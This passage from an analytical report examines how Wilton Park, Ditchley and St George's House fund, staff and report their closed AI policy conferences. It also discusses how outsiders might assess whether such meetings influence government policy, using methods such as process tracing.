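Companies can also pay to join the Global Impact Group, a membership scheme that Wilton Park started in January 2025 to give business a say in international policy discussions. The 32 members include Meta and techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. Their fees came to £195,000, or about £6,100 each if every member paid for the full year. At that rate, Meta's fee would be less than a thousandth of Wilton Park's income. A fee that small is unlikely to give a member much control over the agency, though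 it may lead to introductions.

Wilton Park's accounts mark some organisations as "intellectual" partners, which means they gave no money. Its policy events brought in an average of £121,000 each in 2025/26.

Wilton Park held *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026 in partnership with Britain's technology department, DSIT, and the children's charity NSPCC. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on media and technology, supported the event. In 2025/26, DSIT was a paying partner of Wilton Park and Common Sense Media's British arm was an intellectual partner. The April event falls in the following year's accounts, so it is still unclear who paid for it. It is also unclear whether Google paid for the meeting on AI in the governments of emerging economies, on which it partnered with Wilton Park. Google is not among the partners or Global Impact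 Group members for 2025/26.

### Ditchley's money

Ditchley relies far less on money from people with a stake in the next conference. Catherine Wills left it property and investments worth about £75 million. The Ditchley Foundation plans to increase its investments to £70 million and spend no more than 3% of them a year.

The legacy makes the headline income figures misleading. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE DITCHLEY FOUNDATION*, income was £76.71 million in the year to March 2024 and £6.45 million in the next. Excluding legacies, donations fell from about £1.05 million to £0.73 million, while spending rose to £4.64 million, so donations covered about 16% of spending in the later year. Ditchley can risk offending any one donor, but it still needs donors, since 3% of £70 million is £2.1 million, less than half of that year's spending.

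Ditchley's accounts for 2023/24 list ten organisations that gave money, including Microsoft, Deutsche Bank, General Motors, the University of California, Berkeley, and two large American foundations, MacArthur and Lumina. Microsoft was the only big AI developer among them. Dozens of individuals also gave, one anonymously. The list gives no amounts, so Microsoft may have contributed a few thousand pounds or a large part of the total.

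The charity register lists no government contracts for Ditchley in the five years to March 2025, and no government grants since a small one in 2020/21. Ditchley does earn some money from the state by hiring out its house, which British officials had begun to book for away days.

Guests at Ditchley's residential events do not pay for accommodation or meals, which the foundation says it provides in exchange for their time and expertise. This helps invited charities and students, who could not easily afford to stay at a country house.

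### How independent are the hosts?

Every host claims to be independent, but the word can mean several things. Wilton Park (2019) said in its framework document at the time that it promoted "independence of views and inquiry rather than advocacy of any particular position". This concerns how people talk at the meeting. Under a stricter definition, a host is independent if it controls a meeting's subject, guest list and resulting text.

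Wilton Park does worst on the choice of subject, because ministry departments proposed the conferences that the Priorities Fund paid for. Partners also help to frame events. The report on the meeting with Google, which sells AI services to governments, is titled *Seizing AI's public sector opportunity through collaboration*. A host working alone might first have asked whether there was an opportunity and who would benefit from it.

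Wilton Park shares control of its guest lists with the organisations that support its events. Under a January 2025 agreement, the Department for Business and Trade pays to "assist" the agency in hosting and organising an event. Wilton Park is formally the organiser and the department a supporter, but Wilton Park needs £121,000 per event, so it has good reason to invite the people its supporter wants. Wilton Park publishes its reports and summaries itself. It is unclear from the summary of the childhood event whether DSIT or the other partners saw a draft.

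Ditchley is more independent, mainly because of the legacy. It claims not to be "bound by the interests of any government, political party or company", and no ministry sets its programme. But it develops some subjects with outsiders, and in April 2023 it worked with the White House's National Security Council on a meeting about controls on investment in Chinese technology. The Lumina Foundation gave money in 2023/24, when its president, Jamie Merisotis, was a Ditchley trustee, and a regular Ditchley summit is named after the foundation. AI companies have some say over guests and subjects through the Programme Committee, but only as advisers. Ditchley has the most control over the text, since the note on the 2023 conference consists of the director's own impressions and commits no participant to them.

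St George's House is harder to judge. Its 2023 participant list mentions no sponsor, and the organisers' decision to leave out existential risk suggests that they felt free to decide the scope themselves.

### The case for selective invitation

One argument for these conferences works only if four claims are all true: officials need what companies and researchers know, they cannot get it through open consultation, the host chooses guests fairly, and anyone left out can reach the government in other ways.

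In February 2023, it was hard to dispute that officials needed this knowledge. According to the Ditchley Foundation's note on that month's conference, the capacity of the British and other Western governments to understand AI and respond to it was "currently very limited". Private companies had built nearly all of the technology, and outsiders could see little of their work. Officials who can test models themselves need less help of this kind.

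But companies have opinions as well as knowledge. A developer may be the only one who can tell an official how often its model makes a particular error. Whether the developer should be liable for that error is a political question, and the company has a stake in the answer and plenty of public ways to state its view. A conversation over dinner will probably cover both, and the official has to distinguish the company's information from its opinions.

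Open consultation may also be able to give officials what they need. Companies can answer consultations in writing, and an official who wants a franker answer can ask for a private meeting. Unlike a private meeting, a conference includes other people who can object, so an official can hear more than one side. At a conference in February 2023, some guests argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, might be as little as zero to three years away. Other scientists there were more sanguine, and the group returned to the question repeatedly.

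This is a good argument for conferences, but it makes the guest list more important. If the point is to hear claims challenged, the host has to invite people able and willing to challenge them.

Private meetings can also run alongside public consultations. When Wilton Park held its meeting on childhood and AI, the British government was already running a national consultation on growing up online. A ministry that does both can check what it hears at the private meeting against what the public tells it.

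### Company capture

One objection to the claim that hosts choose fairly is that AI companies have captured the process. Capture usually means that a public authority comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. This could happen at a conference if companies influence the host's choice of subjects and guests, or if officials hear mostly the companies' side.

Companies have access to these conferences. Google has staff on two advisory bodies. Microsoft sent two people to Ditchley's conference in February 2023 and gave the foundation money in the financial year that began five weeks later. Meta had a guest at the same conference and now pays Wilton Park a membership fee. The opening briefing in 2023 included a demonstration of a NAVER system that telephones elderly people in South Korea, and NAVER's head of AI research was on the guest list. A demonstration like that informs officials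 and also promotes the company.

Defenders can reply that AI companies are rivals with different views. In 2023, guests disagreed about whether to release AI models openly or restrict access to them, a dispute that divides the industry. Defenders can also point to Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who has campaigned publicly against the race to build more powerful AI. The table counts him as industry because he ran a company, but he was unlikely to defend the other nine in that category.

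The conference note also included ideas that were uncomfortable for companies, such as compulsory safety disclosure, legal liability for developers and government-controlled laboratories for the riskiest work. This is decent evidence that company guests did not stifle criticism. It does not rule out capture, because a large company may welcome expensive rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

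Wilton Park's participants rated its selection of guests 4.44 out of 5 on average in 2025/26. The rating does not settle whether the selection is fair, because everyone who answered had been selected. A better test would be to survey people who asked to come and could not, or organisations that work on the same subject.

The evidence shows that technology companies have good access, but it doesn't prove that they have control. At Wilton Park, government influence is a more serious concern. The Foreign Office provides 62% of the agency's income and has a director on its board, and no technology company has a comparable role. If participants there avoid an awkward question about AI, the ministry's preferences are a more likely reason than Meta's membership fee.

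### Those left out

Even if no company gained anything from these meetings, excluding people whose jobs or children AI will affect would still be a problem, because they have an interest in the policies discussed.

The best-known public protest against a closed AI policy meeting was an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, just before the government's Bletchley summit in 2023. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed it. They objected that the summit was closed and that it gave big technology companies too much say and the people most affected by AI too little. The complaint applies only in part to Ditchley, Wilton Park and St George's House, because guests at a residential policy conference cannot commit a government to anything.

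Critics can ask for a wider mix of guests without asking for full representation. Hosts can fairly say that full representation is impractical, because a room of 40 people will never represent the public and a larger one would leave nobody time to speak. But Ditchley, for example, could have made room for a trade unionist in 2023 by inviting one person from Microsoft instead of two.

Wilton Park's event on childhood shows that a host can bring in the people a policy will affect, though hosts may also doubt that people without technical knowledge would add much. Young people designed and led the opening session, in front of officials, regulators and major technology companies. By Wilton Park's own account, many participants thought it was among the best examples they had seen of young people taking a full part in a policy discussion.

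People who are not invited can still answer consultations, write to their MPs or talk to journalists, and a large union or charity can use these routes well. They are less useful while officials are still deciding which problems deserve attention. A ministry has usually settled on its questions before a public consultation starts, whereas a guest at Ditchley in February 2023 could suggest what the questions should be.

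Outsiders also need to know that a discussion has taken place and who took part. Wilton Park publishes its fundraising policy and its spending above £25,000, as a public body should, but there is no public record of its closed events. Ditchley published the names of all 41 participants in 2023. Such a list can give clues to who said what, but without one, a union that suspects it was the only interested party missing cannot check.

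## What the published notes say and how to read them

A conference note is the summary a host publishes after a meeting. The host's director or a rapporteur writes it, and it does not bind the participants. Outsiders may treat it as more official than it is because it is often the only account of the discussion they see.

Minutes are a committee's agreed record of its own business. The minutes of the AI Council (2023), an expert committee that advised the British government, name the two ministers and the members listed for its meeting on 21 June 2023. Committee members can usually correct the minutes at their next meeting, but guests at a residential conference may never meet again as a group.

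A communiqué is a text that governments negotiate and issue together, like the declaration from the Bletchley summit. That summit also produced a chair's statement, which is more like a conference note because the host wrote it. But the UK government (2023) could record agreements between countries and AI companies in it, which a conference note cannot do.

People who sign a statement endorse its text by name, as the scientists who met at Ditchley Park in October 2023 did, so a journalist can reasonably ask them to defend it. It would be unfair to ask a conference guest to defend a note that somebody else wrote.

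### Who writes the notes, and what the disclaimers mean

Ditchley's longer notes end with a disclaimer. *Technology, society and the state* (Ditchley Foundation, 2020) states that it reflects "the Director's personal impressions" and commits no participant to its content or wording. The 2023 note ends the same way. The disclaimer in *The impact of AI on work and education* (Ditchley Foundation, 2024) also mentions "personal impressions" but doesn't specify whose they are.

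The director also opens the plenaries and leads the staff who choose the guests, so is hardly a neutral observer. A director who organised a conference because AI seemed urgent may sincerely hear a lot of urgency in the discussion.

Wilton Park names its rapporteurs. Its standard disclaimer describes the reports as the rapporteurs' "personal interpretations of the proceedings", but adds that they do not necessarily represent the rapporteur's views. This probably means that a rapporteur can report support for a new law without sharing it. Wilton Park also says that recommendations are for participants and are not the policy of Wilton Park, the Foreign Office (FCDO) or the government. It needs this warning more than Ditchley does because it is a Foreign Office agency, and readers could easily take its reports as a sign of what ministers are thinking.

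The 2023 report from St George's House has no disclaimer, and its rapporteur wrote much of it in the first person plural, with phrases such as "we recommend" and "we warn strongly". The participant list comes at the end, like the signatures on an open letter. Nothing shows that any of the participants approved the text, though a careless reader could mistake them for signatories.

The confidentiality rules also affect how the notes are worded. In a report on a March 2026 meeting about inclusive economies, where AI was one of the themes, Wilton Park (2026) explains that its protocol forbids attributing remarks to individuals. A writer who cannot give names has to use phrases like "some participants". Exact numbers can also identify a speaker when the guest list is public, so some of the vagueness in these notes is deliberate.

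### How much the hosts disclose

The hosts' accounts of their AI meetings differ widely in what they tell an outsider, even when the host is the same.

| Meeting | Author given | Guests named | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, February 2020 | Director | 35 | Director's impressions |
| Ditchley, February 2023 | Director | 41 | Director's impressions |
| Ditchley, February 2024 | None | 33 | "Personal impressions" |
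| Ditchley, February–March 2025 | None | None | None |
| St George's House, October 2023 | None, but the list includes a rapporteur | 34, with the rapporteur | None |
| Wilton Park, April 2026 | Alison Dunn | None | Rapporteur's interpretation |
| Wilton Park, May 2026 | Timothy Persons | None | Rapporteur's interpretation |

The 12-page Ditchley note from 2023 lists questions that the conference failed to address properly, including security, AI's environmental impact and what would happen if companies connected AI models to robots. Few hosts admit to such gaps, and the list helps readers avoid mistaking a lack of coverage for a lack of concern.

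The Ditchley Foundation has published six sentences about its 2025 conference on national security, and no fuller note appears to be public. The programme referred only to "any Note later produced", so Ditchley had not promised one. It may have sent a longer text privately to attendees.

The missing detail would have been valuable. The Ditchley Foundation asked about 60 questions in its terms of reference, a briefing paper for participants. These included whether the United States and its companies would go on sharing AI capabilities with allies, and whether the pursuit of artificial general intelligence should become a nationally or internationally governed project. The paper also mentioned TRAIN, a proposed transatlantic network for sharing computing power and data, which had come out of a Ditchley meeting of investors and officials in November 2024. The six-sentence public paragraph answers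 neither question and omits TRAIN. The conference rapporteur was supposed to identify points on which the guests had not agreed, but the paragraph contains none.

There appears to be no public note from Ditchley's 2026 meetings on AI either. For its February conference on AI and work, Ditchley published a description of what it hoped to discuss, such as how to build effective teams of people and machines. The March conference on digital sovereignty had a sequel on 8–10 June, and the Ditchley Foundation's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers II* (2026) likewise describes what the meeting "will consider". These pages are easy to mistake for findings, especially where they state that existing dependencies expose countries to strategic risk, but the organisers wrote them before the meetings took place.

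To prepare Wilton Park's longest AI report, *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026), Persons used AI tools, including to draft some of the text. According to an endnote, he did all the analysis himself and takes full responsibility for the contents. The endnote does not identify the sections that AI helped to draft.

St George's House in Windsor ended its 2023 report with an unedited summary by ChatGPT, which contained an error. The working group on misinformation had offered to have a Cambridge AI centre suggest a manifesto that several political parties could share, and ChatGPT turned this offer into a recommendation. That changes who is responsible, because participants have to carry out their own offer but usually leave a recommendation to others. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and Persons presumably checked his text. But readers can catch ChatGPT's mistake only because the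 full report is printed just before the summary, and outsiders have no record of the Wilton Park conversation to check his text against.

### Ditchley on AI, 2020 to 2025

The February 2020 conference was about how democracies could remain competitive, and true to their values, as technology changed. AI was only part of the subject. Guests disagreed mainly about whether countries should act alone or together. Some wanted Britain to build a much stronger technology sector so that it could set rules rather than follow other countries' rules. Someone likened Britain to an agrarian economy commenting on another country's industrial revolution, a comparison the director called controversial. Other guests replied that national competition would divide the world into "walled gardens" and do little for health, inequality or the climate.

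The Ditchley Foundation reported more support for action at the national level, which guests thought was the most effective level in most areas and often the only one. Governments were also divided internally. Some officials, including those in the British Treasury, preferred to let markets decide which technologies succeeded, while the national security establishment wanted certain technologies to stay in national ownership.

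Under the heading "Ideas, not consensus", the director listed proposals that included a national strategy for AI in education, transparent plans for managing public data and transatlantic work on deterring cyberattacks. The director also asked whether governments should reconsider identity systems before such systems arrived by default. After the February 2023 conference, the director listed ideas ranging from compulsory safety disclosure to government-controlled laboratories, and again said that they did not represent a consensus.

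In February 2024, guests discussed how societies should prepare for AI's effects on work and education. They debated how fast employers would adopt AI. Electricity took decades to spread fully, but anyone with a browser can use a chatbot. Some guests thought the big American companies could decide how the benefits were shared, while others argued that most of the gains eventually reach consumers.

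Participants also disagreed about whether people would still want human carers and teachers. Some firmly believed that they would. The Ditchley Foundation's note then adds that such assumptions might erode over time, "and even, in fact, by next week". That comment is the note writer's own, but a reader who skims could easily attribute it to the conference.

The three recommended actions were to gather evidence on how organisations were responding to AI, to encourage businesses to share data on its effects, and to raise public awareness. These are modest, perhaps because guests could agree that more information was needed without agreeing on what it would show. The most useful passage may be a report that some employers were considering dramatic cuts in graduate recruitment. Private meetings can bring out such news early, but without the employers' names or numbers it is only a lead to investigate.

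The 2025 conference was about how AI would change the threats to democratic countries and what capabilities those countries would need. According to the Ditchley Foundation's paragraph, guests agreed almost unanimously that AI would be transformative and was developing faster than anticipated. They thought that governments understood this intellectually but had not acted on it, and that the gap between what governments said and what they did was growing. They also discussed how AI might be used to develop biological and chemical weapons. The only specific recommendation was that leaders should take part in realistic crisis exercises to experience the scale of the coming change.

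All these notes include complaints that governments are slow. In 2020 guests thought that officials lacked technical knowledge, in 2023 they found governments unprepared, and by 2025 they complained that governments were failing to act. These complaints may be accurate. They are also what one might expect from gatherings of people who work on technology, and they support the case for more conferences to educate officials.

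### St George's House, October 2023

The Windsor consultation was about how to respond to AI risks that were already visible. Its four working groups covered misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities, and lawmaking and regulation. The organisers deliberately left existential risk and bias out of the framework, although participants acknowledged that bias was relevant to their discussions.

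The St George's House report nevertheless states that human misuse of AI is "a greater existential risk" than an independent machine intelligence running out of control. The organisers had taken that question off the agenda, and the report contains no argument comparing the two dangers. The statement is therefore poor evidence of what the guests thought after proper discussion, and no evidence of which danger is greater.

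The main disagreement was between people worried about short-term risks and people worried about long-term ones. The rapporteur admits that the two camps "do not see eye-to-eye", but argues that they can still agree to act on present dangers. That was a reasonable way to get practical work out of a two-day meeting, but it also put the short-term camp's priorities first.

The groups sorted many of their proposals into things they asked for and things they offered. They asked for an accident-reporting system like the one in aviation, a promise from political parties not to use deepfakes, and an international ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, possibly with a tribunal like those in The Hague. They offered to help build a website explaining which bodies regulate AI and how their rules overlap. An outsider can more easily check later whether the website exists than whether a call for greater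 awareness had any effect.

The Windsor participants also predicted that people would abuse AI in the run-up to the 2024 British elections. Early in 2025, the Ditchley Foundation wrote in its terms of reference that AI did not seem to have had the major effect on elections that many had expected, with the possible exception of Romania. The prediction may still have been right, since people can abuse AI without changing a result. But the participants had treated misinformation as a particular priority, and the danger seems to have been smaller than they feared.

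### Wilton Park's two reports of 2026

Participants at Wilton Park's April meeting on childhood discussed how companies and the government could develop and use AI in ways that protect and benefit children. They disagreed most clearly about regulation. Some argued for urgent, binding rules because commercial competition would make voluntary promises ineffective. Participants also warned that strict rules could stifle innovation or drive companies out of Britain. Young people expressed distrust of the systems meant to protect them, while technology companies were more positive about what AI could do.

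Dunn's list of suggested actions for Wilton Park nevertheless includes "Implement binding and urgent regulation on AI", with no sign that the proposal was contested. A reader who goes straight to the list would conclude that the meeting supported it. The safest way to read the heading, "Suggestions for actions included", is that at least one person suggested each item.

Participants also proposed a youth AI safety institute as a next step. The report elsewhere includes proposals for a British institute to set global standards for AI that supports children's development, and for a research institute on AI and childhood. These could be three names for one idea or three separate organisations. The report gives no budget for any of them and does not say who would run the safety institute.

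Other suggestions are more precise. Participants wanted companies to test AI products for safety before young people could use them, and to name an individual responsible for children's safety. They suggested a year-long study comparing schools with high, medium, low and no use of AI. They also proposed a network called Youth TechNet to connect young advocates across the country with government and companies. The young people had complained that organisers often invite the same individuals and that taking part often feels tokenistic.

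The report also mentions a 200% increase in counselling sessions about AI at Childline, a British helpline for children, but doesn't give the period or the starting number. Sessions could have risen from 10 to 30 or from 1,000 to 3,000, which would call for very different responses.

From 11 to 13 May, Wilton Park, Google and the Foreign Office held a meeting on how governments in emerging economies could use AI to improve public services. The guests came from Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and from companies, universities, civil society and international organisations.

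Wilton Park's report contains more than 100 recommendations, sorted by session, and four "priority actions":

- a "trust playbook" to help governments earn and keep public trust in their use of AI
- a shared collection of successful and failed projects
- training for officials in AI governance and procurement, with help from universities
- new ways to pay for computing infrastructure, including sharing it between countries

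One recommendation, to define success before expanding the use of AI, appears in almost the same words under two sessions. Both sessions may have arrived at it, or the drafting may have duplicated it. An outsider cannot tell which, because AI tools were involved and there is no record of the discussion.

Disagreement is hard to find in the report. Several session summaries mention "tensions" and then give a shared conclusion that offers something to each side. According to one, governments should adopt AI quickly enough to meet urgent needs but govern it carefully enough to protect rights. Almost nobody would object to that, because it leaves open how quickly and how carefully. Only the summary of the eighth session sets out "varying views", including on how far to centralise the work, how to measure trust, and whether to put AI or better services in the foreground. The recommendations below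 it take a side on the last of these, saying that governments should lead with public outcomes, "not AI branding", just as the report on childhood turned a disputed point about regulation into a recommendation.

Google's role makes the framing important because the company sells cloud services. Opening remarks drew on a report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy PwC, and on a framework called AI Sprinters, which has four pillars, starting with a cloud-first policy. The conclusions in the highlights recommend that governments advance nearly the same four policies, again starting with the cloud. A Google employee is listed as a collaborator at the end of the report, and Google DeepMind had a session to itself.

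But the session summaries also include advice that a cloud supplier might dislike. Participants urged governments to avoid dependence on a single vendor, insist on exit terms in contracts, and consider smaller models they could run locally. Google's involvement did not keep this advice out of the full text, but the warnings about vendor dependence are missing from the highlights, which a busy minister is most likely to read.

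### One sentence, read closely

The most quotable line about the 2025 Ditchley conference is the Ditchley Foundation's statement that there was "near-unanimous agreement that AI would be transformative". It establishes rather little:

- Whoever wrote the paragraph believed that nearly everyone accepted the claim, and Ditchley was willing to publish this.
- "Near" suggests that at least one person disagreed or held back.

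It leaves much more open:

- There is no count. With 40 guests, "near-unanimous" could mean 39 or perhaps 35, and Ditchley has not published the number who attended.
- The programme had no session for a vote, so the writer may have counted silence as agreement.
- "Transformative" has no definition or date. A general who expects better logistics in ten years and an engineer who expects machines to outperform people in two could both agree.
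- The dissenters are missing, along with their reasons. One sceptic who tests these systems for a living might deserve more weight than a dozen people who had read about them.
- The guests were not a random sample. People who accept an invitation to spend two days discussing AI are likely to think it important, and may well have thought so before they came.

The guests may have been right about AI, but the sentence cannot be used as a poll of experts or as evidence that the conference changed anyone's mind.

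"Some argued" is weaker still. The Ditchley Foundation used it in 2023 for the view that artificial general intelligence might be up to three years away. The phrase shows that the view came up and that the director thought it worth recording, but "some" could mean two people or 15. The guest list is not a reliable way to identify them. In 2020, for example, "some" accused liberal economic values of being a front for a system that was killing the planet, and the list includes a campaigner from Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group. The campaigner seems a likely source, but nothing in the note confirms this, and "some" implies more than one person.

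Ditchley's short paragraphs may overstate how far guests agreed. The foundation has published both a full note and a paragraph on the 2024 conference, so readers can compare them. In the full note, the author offers a personal judgement that AI is likely to change economies fundamentally, and writes that the conference "agreed" on the urgent need to understand AI's effects better. In the paragraph, the foundation reports that the conference agreed that economies were likely to change fundamentally. The guests may well have believed this, but the claim of agreement is stronger than anything the full note says on that point. For 2025 there is only a paragraph, so outsiders can't check the description "near-unanimous" in the same way.

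### Do the notes hide dissent?

Critics can object that conference notes smooth over disagreement and that outsiders cannot check them. Ditchley's two accounts of the February 2023 conference support the first complaint. In the full note, some guests argue that the only responsible step is to slow the development of generative AI, and scientists argue repeatedly about how close artificial general intelligence might be. The Ditchley Foundation's later one-paragraph account mentions disinformation, copyright and the future of work but omits both of those arguments, which were probably the most alarming of the conference.

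The full notes preserve much more of the disagreement. The director kept the call for a slowdown, and added that no one really expected it to happen. The director also recorded a division between guests who thought existing regulation could be adapted and those who thought it wholly inadequate. This is decent evidence that a Ditchley director does not automatically remove sharp disagreement. Readers cannot tell how much disagreement the note omits, because Ditchley does not record its discussions.

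Outsiders can and should check some of the facts. The 2024 note places the Bletchley summit in October 2023, but it took place in November. The mistake is harmless, but nobody caught it, though many of the guests would have known the date. Wilton Park's report on emerging economies gives an average score of 35 out of 100 for responsible AI across 135 countries, taken from an unnamed "forthcoming" study. Policymakers cannot use the figure until somebody identifies the study.

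Hosts can fairly reply to the objection that they don't claim to publish a record or a consensus, and they usually state this plainly in their disclaimers. It would be unreasonable to criticise a director's personal impressions for lacking the precision of minutes. A full transcript would defeat the purpose of the confidentiality rules, and a text that every guest had to approve might contain only platitudes.

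The reply works well for the 2020 and 2023 Ditchley notes, whose lists of ideas come with a warning about consensus, but poorly when a host writes that participants "agreed" or that an event "concluded" something. Those words mean there was a consensus, and a disclaimer at the bottom of the last page does not change that. The 2025 paragraph has no disclaimer at all. People who quote a note in a speech or policy paper will also tend to use the striking sentence and omit the disclaimer.

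Hosts could fix much of this without naming anyone. A director could ask for a show of hands on the main conclusions and publish the totals, if the minority was large enough to keep its members anonymous. The rapporteur could invite dissenters to write a paragraph. Even a line on whether guests had seen the draft would help readers decide how much weight to give the word "agreed".

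## What would count as influence, and what the hosts measure

A conference influences policy when a government or summit acts differently than it would have without the conference. The difference can be small, such as a ministry adopting a policy in May instead of October. Persuading a ministry to drop a plan also counts, although outsiders may never learn that the plan existed.

A conference influences policy only if officials would have acted differently without it. Suppose an official hears from a scientist at Ditchley that a new AI model can find serious flaws in software, and the ministry starts testing for this. If the scientist was going to brief the ministry a week later anyway, the conference made almost no difference, though the official may sincerely remember that the idea came from Ditchley.

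Many evaluators claim only that an activity contributed to a policy change. *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy* (Tsui, Hearn and Young, 2014) describes a tension between contribution and attribution, which credits the change to one activity. Contribution is the weaker claim but often the more realistic one, since most policies have several causes. But "contributed" can mean anything from "made it happen" to "was going on at the time", so the word is informative only if the person using it can describe what would have been different without the conference.

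### Five forms of influence

A conference can affect policy in at least five ways:

- It can put a subject on the agenda. One participant told Wilton Park that a framework for the Congo Basin, then under negotiation, was "first discussed at Wilton Park".
- It can change someone's view. In 2025/26, 59% of respondents to Wilton Park's feedback survey agreed that their event had introduced new approaches or perspectives, though people can hear a new view without adopting it.
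- It can supply wording. According to Wilton Park's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025), an event with the environment department, Defra, in September 2024 produced a set of principles for inclusive action on biodiversity. Britain's nature minister, Mary Creagh, then launched them at a UN conference.
- It can introduce people who later work together. A participant credited a Wilton Park event with bringing together Canada, Britain and the World Organisation for Animal Health, which launched a project on running laboratories where resources are scarce.
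- It can lend respectability to a position that somebody already holds. One participant valued Wilton Park's support for a new network because it gave the work "credibility and authority".

Wording is the easiest of these to trace, because anyone can compare two texts. Tracing a changed view is much harder, since an outsider would need to know what the person thought beforehand.

Influence is harder to classify when a conference makes an existing view more respectable. For example, an official who already wants stricter rules on AI can tell a minister that experts at the conference agreed. If the minister acts on this, the conference has influenced policy even if nobody there learned anything.

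Tsui and colleagues distinguish influence through official channels from influence through personal relationships, and working alongside decision-makers from putting public pressure on them. Residential policy conferences mostly work informally and alongside decision-makers. A public campaign leaves petitions and press coverage, but a conversation on a walk round the grounds may leave no public trace. The lack of a trace is therefore only weak evidence that a conference had no effect, and it is not evidence that the conference had an effect.

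### The argument in four premises

People who claim that a conference changed a decision usually rely on four premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The right people attended | A guest had a hand in the decision | Guests had senior job titles |
| They learned something or changed their minds | A record of their views before and after | They found the event interesting |
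| They carried it back | A memo, a briefing or a follow-up meeting at the ministry | They intended to tell colleagues |
| The decision differed as a result | Drafts from before and after, or an account of the options by those who decided | The decision came after the conference |

The whole claim is less likely than any one of its parts. If each of the four premises were 80% likely, given the ones before it, the claim would be about 41% likely. A host with good evidence for three of the premises may still have a poor case.

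Seniority is only a rough guide to whether the right people attended, because a junior official drafting the relevant strategy may matter more than a retired ambassador. To show that a guest changed their mind, a host would have to ask guests for their opinions before they arrived, and none of the three hosts appears to publish such a survey.

Ministries' files may well contain evidence that guests brought ideas back, and a researcher could use a freedom of information request to get the memos officials wrote after a conference. But a memo would show only that an idea reached the ministry. To show that Ditchley's February 2023 conference changed British AI policy, or that the scientists' dialogue at Ditchley Park changed the summit agendas, the researcher would also need evidence that someone then decided differently.

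The argument fits some forms of influence better than others. Two officials who meet at dinner can later write a joint proposal without either changing their mind. It may be enough for each to learn that the other exists and is easy to work with.

### How process tracing works

Process tracing is a method for testing an explanation of a single event. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* recommends it when evaluators have no suitable comparison. An investigator sets out the supposed chain of causes, then lists the evidence they would expect if the explanation were true and if it were false, because evidence that would exist either way is of little use.

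The guidance describes three strengths of evidence. An explanation that fails a hoop test is probably false, but passing one adds little support. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, though its absence does not refute it. Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely.

For a conference, an investigator can check four things:

- **Timing.** This is a hoop test. If ministers settled the policy before the guests arrived, the conference did not cause it. If they settled it afterwards, the claim merely survives.
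- **Matching text.** A phrase such as "responsible AI" in both a conference note and a government paper is a straw in the wind, because everyone uses it. An unusual proposal that appears first in the note and then in the paper, with the same odd details, is close to a smoking gun.
- **Testimony from decision-makers.** A private memo from the time is better than a thank-you letter to the host. The best witness was present when the ministry decided and has no reason to flatter anyone.
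- **Rival explanations.** A scandal, an election, a rival government's announcement or a different meeting might account for the decision.

Hosts choose topical subjects, so governments are often about to act on them anyway. It would be surprising, for example, if policy on the subjects that the Priorities Fund supports had not changed afterwards. This is another possible explanation for policy changes that follow a conference, and hosts have good reason to overlook it.

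Evaluators can put numbers on such judgements with Bayesian updating, a standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *p* be the probability, before seeing the evidence, that the conference influenced the decision. Let *a* be the probability of finding the evidence if it did, and *b* the probability of finding it if it did not. Once the evidence turns up, the probability of influence becomes:

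*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In an invented example, an investigator starts with a 30% probability that a conference influenced a policy. A grateful quotation from a participant might turn up 90% of the time if the conference mattered and 60% of the time if it did not, because people are polite. Finding one would raise the probability to only 39%. An unusual paragraph in the policy that matches one from the conference might turn up 50% of the time if the conference mattered and 5% of the time if it did not. Finding that instead would raise the probability to 81%, so one good document can be stronger evidence than a page of praise.

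### The gorilla permits

IIED, a research institute for environment and development, used the method to find out whether a conservation network had influenced the Uganda Wildlife Authority. The authority had raised local communities' share of the fee tourists pay to see mountain gorillas, from $5 to $10 a permit, and the network regarded this as one of its successes.

In IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017), the evaluation researcher Barbara Befani explains that the network was one cause among others. Communities were pressing for more money, particularly because the authority had just raised the overall fee. One member of the network also belonged to the authority. The network's research had worried the authority by linking illegal activity in the park to discontent over how the authority shared the revenue.

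The evaluators judged that the network "appeared to have accelerated and shaped" the decision, according to IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda*. This is more useful than "the network succeeded" because it describes what the network may have changed. But the evaluators were not very confident in parts of the account because they could not speak to people who might have given stronger evidence. Confidentiality rules can cause the same problem for anyone investigating a conference.

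Process tracing can explain how a cause worked but "cannot estimate the net effect", as IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* warns. Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016), in *Clearing the fog*, go further and argue that evaluators of policy change should stop trying to measure net effects and test a clearly defined story instead. Their advice is sensible for a single decision, since there is no second Uganda without the network to use as a comparison. But the definition of influence still depends on whether the decision would have been different. Process tracing can make an investigator more or less confident that it would have been, but it can't show how different the decision would have been.

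### The 2023 review and Wilton Park's new surveys

Wilton Park began its current surveys after the UK government's *Public Body Review* (2024) concluded that it made valued contributions but needed to do more to demonstrate "discrete and tangible impacts". The review called for an urgent update of Wilton Park's theory of change, the written account of how its events are supposed to produce results. It also called for regular feedback from the policy teams and embassies that might use those results.

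The UK government accepted both recommendations and reported that Wilton Park had hired an impact manager to carry them out. Wilton Park's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024) summarises the review more favourably, as having "confirmed" the agency's value. This summary is fair but omits the criticism most relevant to influence.

In May 2024 the agency launched a survey of people who had attended its events 6, 12 or 24 months earlier. It averages their answers into a score for policy impact. For answers collected between April 2025 and January 2026, the average score was 83%, against a benchmark of 70%. Science and technology scored highest of any theme, at 86%.

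### What the 83% measures

Wilton Park describes the 83% as an average across "a range of metrics". It is not the share of events that changed a policy or the share of participants who saw a policy change. The annual reports do not give the survey's questions or response rate, and Wilton Park's public *Monitoring and evaluation* page describes the surveys only in general terms.

The score could depend heavily on which questions are asked. Wilton Park groups participants' comments under headings that include networks, knowledge, projects and policy. If the score were the average of one rating for each of these four, ratings of 95% for networks, knowledge and projects and 47% for policy would give a score of 83%. The real questions may be much tougher, but readers cannot tell.

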